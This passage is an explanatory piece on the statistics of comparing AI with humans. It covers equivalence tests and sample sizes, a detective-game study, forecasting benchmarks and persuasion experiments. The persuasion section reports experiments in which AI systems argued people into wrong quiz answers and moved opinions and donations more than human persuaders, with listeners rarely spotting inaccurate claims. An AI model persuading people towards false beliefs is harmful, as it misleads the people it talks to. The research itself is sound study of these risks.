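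The usual way to show parity is an equivalence test, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. One test then asks whether the data rule out a true difference of −Δ or lower, and another whether they rule out +Δ or higher:

*t*<sub>L</sub> = (*M*<sub>AI</sub> − *M*<sub>H</sub> + Δ) / *SE* and *t*<sub>U</sub> = (*M*<sub>AI</sub> − *M*<sub>H</sub> − Δ) / *SE*,

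where *SE* is the standard error of the difference. The researcher can claim equivalence only if *t*<sub>L</sub> is high enough and *t*<sub>U</sub> low enough for both tests to be significant. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end. Takita and colleagues' comparison with non-experts would fail even with a margin of 10 points. A researcher who only wants to show that the AI is no worse than people needs just the first test.

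Lakens (2017) shows in *Equivalence Tests* that an equivalence test and an ordinary significance test can give any combination of results. Both can be significant if a difference is real but smaller than the equivalence margin. If neither is significant, the data are inconclusive.

Whether a trial shows two groups to be equivalent depends heavily on the margin. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 2 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who could not, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. This result shows equivalence if the margin is 10 points but is inconclusive if the margin is 5. A researcher who sets the margin after seeing the interval can therefore choose which of these conclusions to report.

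Statistics can't determine the margin. *baymedr*, which describes software for such tests, leaves it to experts in the field or regulators. American drug regulators, for example, accept a generic drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of its absorption to the original's lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Another approach is to ask the people affected. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, patients with lower back pain begin to call themselves "slightly better" when their pain falls by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, so a smaller difference between treatments may not matter to them. A study of AI empathy could likewise set its margin at the smallest difference in ratings at which recipients say one reply helped more than another.

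When there is no such evidence, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect. With 100 people in each group, that gives a margin of about *d* = 0.41. The suggestion is practical, but it bases the margin on the study's resources rather than on how large a difference matters. A *d* of 0.41 is a win rate of about 61% by the formula for the probability of superiority, and few people would call that a tie. Narrower margins need larger samples. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the two sides are equal, a study needs about 430 observations in each group for a margin of *d* = 0.2, and about 1,700 for 0.1.

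### How many comparisons are enough

Showing that the AI is ahead can take a large sample too. Suppose its true win rate is 60%, and a researcher wants an 80% chance (80% power) of distinguishing this from 50% at the 5% significance level. The number of independent pairings needed is

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A true win rate of 55% would require about 780 pairings, since halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number. With only 50 pairings, a study would detect the 60% win rate less than a third of the time. It would usually find "no significant difference" for the AI in the comforting example, even though that AI is better than 98% of people.

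These numbers apply only to independent pairings. If 50 raters each compare the same ten pairs of texts, the study has 500 votes, but the votes on any one pair tend to agree because the raters have read the same two texts. Where *m* raters judge each pair and the correlation between their votes is *ρ*, the number of independent pairings that *n* votes are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With a correlation of 0.2, the 500 votes give about as much information as 46 independent pairings. Recruiting more raters barely helps, because ten pairs of texts can never give more information than 10/0.2 = 50 independent pairings. Extra raters measure those ten pairs more precisely, but a claim about the AI's replies in general needs more texts. It also needs more authors, because a study that uses replies from five crisis-line volunteers has a sample of five volunteers, however many people rate the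 replies.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much the standard error grows when the calculation allows for test questions that come in related groups. It tripled on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and nearly doubled on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. One remedy is to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups, such as all the votes on one pair of texts, instead of single votes.

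When the AI and the humans answer the same questions, Miller also recommends subtracting their scores question by question before averaging, which gives a more precise estimate from a small sample. A hard question tends to be hard for both, so the subtraction removes much of the variation that comes from difficulty. If the two sides' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the estimated lead has half the variance it would have if each side had answered a separate set of questions, the same reduction as doubling the number of questions would give.

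### Placing models among people: *Watson & Holmes*

Few researchers try to work out an AI's percentile on a judgement task from human scores they collected themselves. Leelawat and Griffin (2026) did so in *Watson & Holmes*, using the detective board game of the same name. Each case has an introduction, about 15 locations with written clues, and a few questions, such as how the victim died. Human and AI players chose which location to visit next, and answered all the questions after the introduction and after every visit. The publisher doesn't put the texts online, so the models had probably not seen them in training.

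The human players were five computer science undergraduates at University College London. Each solved a practice case and then 11 cases with 37 questions in all, typically taking about an hour per case. They earned the London Living Wage, and the best scorer on each case received double pay. Every answer got a mark from 0 to 3. A player's overall score averaged the mean mark at the end of the case and the mean mark over all stages, so it rewarded solving a case early as well as fully.

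GPT-4.1 marked the answers, using a model answer and detailed guidance for each question. On sample answers, it gave the same mark as a human marker 87.4% of the time, almost as often as two human markers agreed with each other (88.6%). But the researchers wrote those sample answers, so the check didn't test whether GPT-4.1 favoured answers written by AI, including its own.

| Player | Overall score | Estimated percentile | 95% interval |
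|---|---|---|---|
| Five students | 0.89, 1.29, 1.55, 1.61, 1.80 | | |
| Student average | 1.43 | 50th | |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.45 | 53rd | 0 to 91 |
| GPT-5 | 2.10 | 98th | 86 to 100 |

The students' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the formula for the share exceeded gives GPT-5 a percentile of Φ((2.10 − 1.43) / 0.31), or about 98%. (The usual correction for a small sample raises the standard deviation to 0.35 and gives 97%.) GPT-4.1's lead of 0.02 puts it just above the middle. Leelawat and Griffin calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the students, the questions and five runs of each model. The interval for GPT-4.1 is so wide that the model could be worse than nearly all such students or better than nine in ten. Percentiles are least certain near the middle because scores cluster there, so a small error in the human average changes the percentile a lot.

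Leelawat and Griffin call the top 5% of the reference group "expert" level, but the group consisted of students at a leading university, who probably reason better than most people but have no training in detection. Some may not have tried their hardest. Slower players scored much higher, and Leelawat and Griffin suspect that double pay for the winner discouraged those who expected to lose.

The 98th percentile estimate also depends on the assumption that human scores follow a bell curve, since no student scored anywhere near 2.10. Without that assumption, the study shows only that GPT-5 beat five people out of five. An AI that was better than 55% of such students would still beat five chosen at random about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To support "top 5%" with the same confidence without the bell curve, GPT-5 would have had to beat 59 students out of 59.

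## Forecasting: judgement that events can check

Unlike players of the detective game, forecasters have to answer before a right answer exists. Their forecasts are then scored against what happened, so an examiner's taste doesn't affect the result. The research organisation Epoch AI also points out that an AI can't have learned the outcome from its training data.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock used forecasts to test human experts for much the same reason. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts of the cold war disagreed on fundamentals. He collected their predictions, waited, and reported in 2005 that the specialists had barely done better than chance. His later work described a small group, the superforecasters, who did much better, and he is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasts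 are scored on what happens, however persuasive the explanation, and Harford thinks this method suits language models because they share the experts' talent for plausible self-justification.

Events can check a forecast only if the forecaster commits to a number beforehand. In a backtest, an AI "forecasts" events that have already happened, so the tester has to keep it from seeing any information from after the supposed forecast date, including on the web. It also takes many forecasts to judge a forecaster, because someone who gives an event a 70% chance hasn't necessarily made a mistake if it doesn't happen.

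### Two ways of scoring

The Brier score for a yes/no question is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose that two forecasters estimate the chance that a central bank will cut interest rates, which it does, and that a minister will resign, which she doesn't.

| Forecaster | Rate cut (happened) | Resignation (didn't happen) | Average |
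|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80%, scoring 0.04 | 30%, scoring 0.09 | 0.065 |
| Bold | 95%, scoring 0.0025 | 60%, scoring 0.36 | 0.181 |

The bold forecaster did better on the rate cut but lost far more on the resignation. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating doesn't pay in the long run. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

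which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The second term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove.

ForecastBench converts the average Brier score *B* into an index, 100 × (1 − √*B*). Perfect forecasts score 100 on this index, and always guessing 50% scores 50. The cautious forecaster would get 74.5 and the bold one 57.4.

Metaculus compares two teams directly with a head-to-head score,

100 × ln(*p*<sub>bots</sub> / *p*<sub>pros</sub>),

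where each *p* is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If the bold forecaster were the bots and the cautious one the professionals, the bots would gain 100 × ln(0.95/0.80) ≈ 17 points on the rate cut. On the resignation, the teams gave 40% and 70% to the minister staying, so the bots would lose 56 points. Their average would be about −19. Both teams answer the same questions, so a hard set doesn't disadvantage either of them.

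### ForecastBench and the July 2026 finding

A round of ForecastBench has 500 questions, half from data series (dataset questions) and half from prediction platforms (market questions). Its human baseline, the best known in forecasting, is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who answered one set in July 2024. Market and dataset questions count equally towards the overall score, so half of the superforecasters' score comes from only 57 resolved market questions, compared with 521 resolved dataset questions for the other half.

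Harford gives the overall scores as they stood in autumn 2026.

| Forecaster | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models with no special tuning | over 61 | about 0.15 |

The specialised systems forecast much better than ordinary people, but the untuned models do slightly worse than ordinary people. The claim that "AI forecasts better than most people" therefore applies to purpose-built systems such as Cassi AI's. The gap between specialised and general models may not last, since *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind.

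In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind as well as for Cassi's system. The case for parity is weaker for the xAI and DeepMind entries, which had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, compared with 0.41 for Cassi's.

AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had reported a human lead of 80.3 to 75.8 on those questions. By August, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6.

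The Forecasting Research Institute values market questions as tests of judgement about novel events, but Good Judgment objects that some of them don't test this. One of the Institute's own examples was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a forecaster could approach with a sports database. Because the set includes such questions, a one-point lead on it is weak evidence of better judgement about unprecedented events. The Institute doesn't claim otherwise, and describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

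The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In October, Harford wrote that the Institute was still gathering human forecasts, and by early December it had published no results.

### Professionals against bots on the same questions

Metaculus' matches between bots and ten professional forecasters, called Pros, offer a more direct comparison. Metaculus has held six matches since 2024, including the one in early 2026. It chooses the Pros for their records on its site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. It chooses the AI team's ten bots by their scores on a separate set of questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions that decide the match.

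Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the conditions in early 2026. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the Pros had said. The questions covered subjects from elections to Tesla deliveries, and all resolved within about five months.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
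|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The interval in that row is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935.

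The bots did not improve over the first four seasons, and their worst result was in the fourth. The jump to spring 2026 is too large to be noise, since the intervals for the two seasons are far apart. If the Pros gave 80% to what happened, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave it about 65%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 79%. The further change in the summer could easily be chance.

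The Pros have still scored higher than the bots in every match, and without an equivalence test, neither of the last two results proves that the bots are as good. The spring interval does limit how far behind the bots could be. At its lower end, the bots would give about 76% where the Pros gave 80%.

An average can also hide how the two sides differ. In the spring, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, according to Metaculus, so counting wins alone would overstate the Pros' lead. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number (3.47) and behind on yes/no questions (−2.51) and multiple choice (−5.02), though the samples were small.

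Individual Pros have kept more of their lead than the team has. In the combined ranking of people and bots, they took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the top four. These rankings slightly exaggerate the difference in judgement, because they add up points, as the Metaculus Cup does, and some bots missed questions because of technical failures. One of Preseen's bots had the fifth-best average in the spring but placed 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

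In these results, "AI" also refers only to a few selected bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots lost clearly, scoring −12.08. The selected bots are also becoming more elaborate. Metaculus enters simple bots that run a search and give a model one standard prompt. The best of these placed second out of 96 in mid-2025, but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

AI's most eye-catching results have come in the Metaculus Cup, where the percentile depends heavily on which entrants are counted. On 20 August 2026, with the summer Cup still under way, AI systems held first place and five of the top ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings. De Neufville is a superforecaster who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. Although he now works with Preseen, he likens the Cup to exhibition matches. Alexander goes further,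 citing a September 2026 Economist article on the Cup and writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. "Equal" fits the evidence from the Pro matches better than "beat", and only for teams.

De Neufville thinks that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. People often rely on judgement because the full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. If he is right, forecasting scores show that AI can match skilled people at a task for which people need judgement, but not that it has the same kind of judgement.

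### The dispute over parity

Most of the objections concern ForecastBench. Good Judgment, which has made many of them, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Cassi and Preseen have the opposite interest. Most of the arguments can still be checked against data.

**The human baseline dates from 2024.** The AI systems are now answering different questions, which may be easier or harder. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each score for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, a lead of 0.0173. Cassi's system led the market by 0.0220 on the questions it answered.

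Dominus found that forecasters gain most over the market where the market is least certain, so the correction could mislead if it ignores which kinds of question the superforecasters faced. But allowing for their mix of questions only moves their lead from 0.0173 to 0.0179. This check can't show whether the markets have become harder to beat since 2024.

Good Judgment's point about dataset questions is stronger, because developers now know the data sources and question types and can prepare for a test that the superforecasters took without warning. The Pro matches avoid both problems, since people and bots answer the same new questions in the same week. In 2026 these matches also showed near-parity, and the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone. Good Judgment's July article cited the Pros' large lead in earlier matches to support its case, but Metaculus had not yet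 published the spring analysis.

**The comparison is between a crowd and one AI system.** A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that this is unfair to the AI, because the median of a crowd usually beats most of its members. By that argument, an AI that ties with the median is better than a typical superforecaster. But Cassi's system combines several models, so it is something of a crowd itself.

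Good Judgment makes the opposite complaint, that the crowd was too weak. It says that about eight superforecasters answered each question under severe time pressure, whereas its basic paid service uses at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. Both complaints are fair, because the ForecastBench median is probably harder to beat than one superforecaster and easier to beat than a professional team. The spring match gives some idea of how Cassi compares with individuals. All ten Pros finished above its bot, but the margins could have been due to chance, and the version that did so well on ForecastBench dates from May, after the match.

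**Systems may be copying market prices.** On market questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the price from ten days before the forecast is due. The Institute found that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and that the model submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment argues that the top systems may also be copying prices, but less directly.

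Copying the market price explains much of the simpler models' performance. Dominus compared the benchmark's own test models with and without the price. Having it raised their score on market questions from 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%, to 68.1. A program that submitted the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so any market score below about 71 is no evidence of forecasting skill.

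Copying the market price can't fully explain the top scores, though. Cassi scored 76.6, while copying alone would earn 72.3 even with a live price from the day the forecast is due. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. Cassi and the superforecasters both seem to have started from the price and improved on it by similar amounts. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes a comparable result for a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. On heavily traded markets, the system was less accurate than the price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone, so the system's forecasts must have contained information that the price didn't reflect.

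A test by the Financial Times is less favourable to AI. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper backtested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024. The system did only as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was at one point below 90%. This supports the suspicion that AI relies on market prices where good ones exist. It is weak evidence that superforecasters have better judgement, because the Fed makes only about eight rate decisions a year and Good Judgment picked the example.

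**With so many entrants, some will do well by luck.** Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price. The price clearly beat 442 of them. Only Cassi's system and the superforecaster median clearly beat the price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, and neither result remains significant after correcting for 527 tests. About 90 entries might have been no better or worse than the price, and chance alone would make roughly two of those appear to beat it.

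Dominus replies that the search didn't pick out these two, since other people had named both weeks before. That is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's fixed reference from the start, but less so for Cassi, because the Institute singled out its system for topping the leaderboard, largely on the same questions. Cassi's results on different questions are a better answer. Its bot placed sixth among 173 bots in the spring Metaculus tournament and was fourth in the summer Cup in August. Luck is unlikely to explain all three results, though it may well explain a one-point lead over the superforecasters.

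### Questions that nobody has tested properly

Nearly all this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years ahead, but most of the questions resolved so far are short-term. A forecaster who is good at short-term questions may not be good at long-term ones, and the only way to test this directly is to wait for the long-term questions to resolve.

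Rare events are difficult for a different reason, which is that the Brier score barely penalises small errors in probability, even when they are large in proportion. Suppose that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and a forecaster says 3%. The mistake adds only (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004 per question to the forecaster's expected Brier score. The gap between Cassi and the superforecasters on market questions, which may be noise, is about 12 times as large. An insurer who trusted the 3% figure would overestimate its losses threefold, yet the forecaster would look almost perfect on a leaderboard. On about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five points of 0% or 100%, but these questions do little to separate a good forecaster of rare events from a careless one.

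Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on these around late 2025 and found it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters, and would not guess whether it was better than an average intelligent person. They expected results from a new benchmark within a few months.

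Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so their victory would predict a crash without helping to cause it. Nobody can rerun an election to check, so the Institute is testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. They can then check causal forecasts against the results, though success in a game may not carry over to politics.

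Alexander writes that the top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it has since solved one. That miss alone proves little, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a bias. Matching superforecasters therefore doesn't show that an AI can forecast AI progress well.

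## Persuasion: judgement measured by its effect on other people

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking onlookers who argued better or by measuring how far listeners' opinions moved. *This House Debates AI* used onlookers. The language model Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters, and five raters judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of the debates and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. But a rater can admire an argument without being persuaded by it, so a claim that AI is more persuasive needs evidence of how far listeners' opinions moved.

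Hackenburg and colleagues have produced the most complete evidence of this kind. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Three of the experiments measured opinions. Listeners rated their agreement with a UK policy, and the software paired them at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. They rated the policy again after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

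The non-political chat is the control. People's answers can drift between two surveys even when nobody has argued with them, and that drift should not count as persuasion. If agreement rises by 10 points after a persuasive chat and by 2 after a non-political one, the estimated persuasive effect is 8 points.

### The human persuaders and the size of the gap

| Persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
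|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour; about £8 bonus per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice; 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation; same prizes | 21 days' notice; 8 paid hours of research; 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
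| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour; about £10 per conversation; same prizes | 16 paid hours in total; about 25 conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points. It beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, more than the 3.6 points by which the debaters beat random laypeople.

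The tournament winners were the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary people who had competed over four rounds. Their scores came from new conversations in the main experiment, so luck in the tournament did not inflate them. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they did no better than the tournament winners. Canvassers do not usually work by typing to strangers, so the format may have hidden some of their skill.

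The AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among listeners who were fairly opposed to the policy at the start and 3.7 among those who were fairly favourable. Part of that difference may come from the scale, because someone who already agrees strongly can't move much higher on it.

No individual came close to the AI either. The highest of the 318 individual estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same two experiments. Without the shrinkage applied to those estimates, three persuaders were significantly better than the AI at the 5% level, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been as good as the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues put the chance that a new persuader from any of these groups would exceed the AI at under 0.1%. That figure assumes that people's true persuasiveness follows a bell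 curve with very little spread, and the spread among debaters was too small for the model to estimate at all. With only about 18 conversations per debater, the experiments could have missed one exceptional person.

### What closed the gap

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried coaching the human debaters. They gave returning debaters a tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have said at any point. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable factual claims, but their effect on opinion rose by only 1.0 point, which was not significant (−0.5 to 2.5). The AI's lead over debaters, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

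Limiting the AI's message length and speed worked much better. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the AI to write short messages, adjusted the target length daily until its average matched the debaters', and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). An interval this narrow would pass an equivalence test with a margin of two points, so the result is evidence that the AI and the debaters performed about equally, not just a failure to find a difference.

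The AI's advantage therefore depended on how much it could write in a given time. Hackenburg and colleagues think this matters because writing more lets the AI make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Under the restriction, listeners' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. When the analysis controlled for the number of claims, AI had no significant advantage over people.

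The evidence for throughput is stronger than the evidence for claims, because the experiment changed length and speed directly but never changed the number of claims independently. The coaching results also don't fully fit the claims explanation. Coached debaters made 54% more claims, or 1.6 extra, which implies a rise from about 3 per conversation to about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims in messages of similar length, yet only tied with them. Either the debaters' individual claims must have been more persuasive, or something else they wrote must have made up the difference.

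### Better judgement or greater output

The results mostly favour greater output, rather than better judgement, as the explanation for AI's persuasiveness. A human persuader has to guess which argument will matter to the listener, whereas an AI that can make 37 claims in 15 minutes hardly needs to choose. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, one might be the argument the listener cares about, or a long list might simply look like a strong case, but none of these explanations requires the AI to have better judgement than a human debater.

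Still, the restricted AI matched some of the world's best debaters after they had researched the issues for about 16 paid hours and practised against it. Its effect was about five points larger than that of random laypeople, so it would almost certainly have beaten them at human speed too. It might also be able to do better than a tie with the debaters in short messages. It was instructed to give as much information as possible, which earlier research had found effective without a human-length limit, but a different strategy might suit 50-word messages better.

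The human persuaders also had a handicap. To keep out AI-generated text, the software disabled copying and pasting, and they couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who can paste prepared answers would be less slow compared with the AI.

### Persuasion and truth

A persuader scores just as well for moving someone towards a false belief as towards a true one. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with opinion change. Listeners were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only weakly (0.05) with listeners' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

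Policy questions have no answer key, so these experiments can't show whether listeners ended up closer to the truth. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions, with bonuses for accuracy, while a persuader argued for an assigned answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The persuaders were either laypeople, who could earn bonuses for success, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024).

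When Claude was the persuader, quiz takers gave the answer it argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Both rates overstate the persuaders' influence, because someone who ignores the persuader will still often give the answer being argued for. The accuracy scores are more informative because they can be compared with the scores of people who took the quiz alone.

| Quiz takers | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
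|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Alone | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders raised it by 7.8 points and lowered it by the same amount. Claude's advantage was larger in deception, but most quiz takers resisted wrong answers from both.

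The finding supports a narrower claim than the debate experiments do, because the comparison group was paid laypeople and the main result came from one model. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and people across earlier studies. It also found that AI was more persuasive in conversation than in one-off messages when other factors were held constant, so the newer experiments used the format in which AI does better.

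Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude won because it expressed more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues tested that explanation and found that their AI systems used fewer emphatic words than people did, and that adjusting for such language did not reduce the AI's lead. Claude's messages in the quiz were more than twice as long as the human ones (29 words against 13), so the throughput explanation could account for the results of both studies.

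Claude's lead in the quiz began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, which Liu and colleagues attribute to people discovering that it was unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested when people discover this. University students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable AI 67% of the time and with the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they did not notice that they were getting bad advice, and the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. People in most political arguments don't get that feedback either.

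### From opinions to money

An AI's success at changing opinions may not predict its success at changing behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems talk to people about real petitions, then measured support for the petition and whether people signed it. In their second experiment, a conversation with AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But an information-heavy approach, one of the best at changing opinions, was the worst of eight at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the approaches.

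Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on actions was 0.05. With so few combinations, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But a lead on opinions can't be treated as proof of a lead on actions. The petition experiments also had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether AI or people would do better.

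The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues partly fills that gap. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6. They instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Each listener then received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity.

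Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, a difference of 14.7p (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave donated more on average.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real giving. The firm's record supports the objection. Its £824,297 came from 22,583 donors, an average of about £36.50, and giving that much is a different decision from giving away part of an unexpected pound. The experiment does show that the AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers.

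### How long the effect lasts and where it might disappear

In September 2026, 2,782 listeners from the opinion experiments answered the policy questions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

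The 1.9 points that remained are hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, because politeness would be unlikely to last for months. The other 11 points could have been politeness or real changes of mind that wore off. For a lasting change, a campaign would probably have to repeat the conversation, but the experiments don't show whether repetition would build up the effect.

All the conversations were in text, between strangers, with listeners who were paid to take part. The finding that AI beats "experts" covers competitive debaters and charity canvassers, but not experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. A friend or family doctor might do better than any stranger, because the listener already trusts them.

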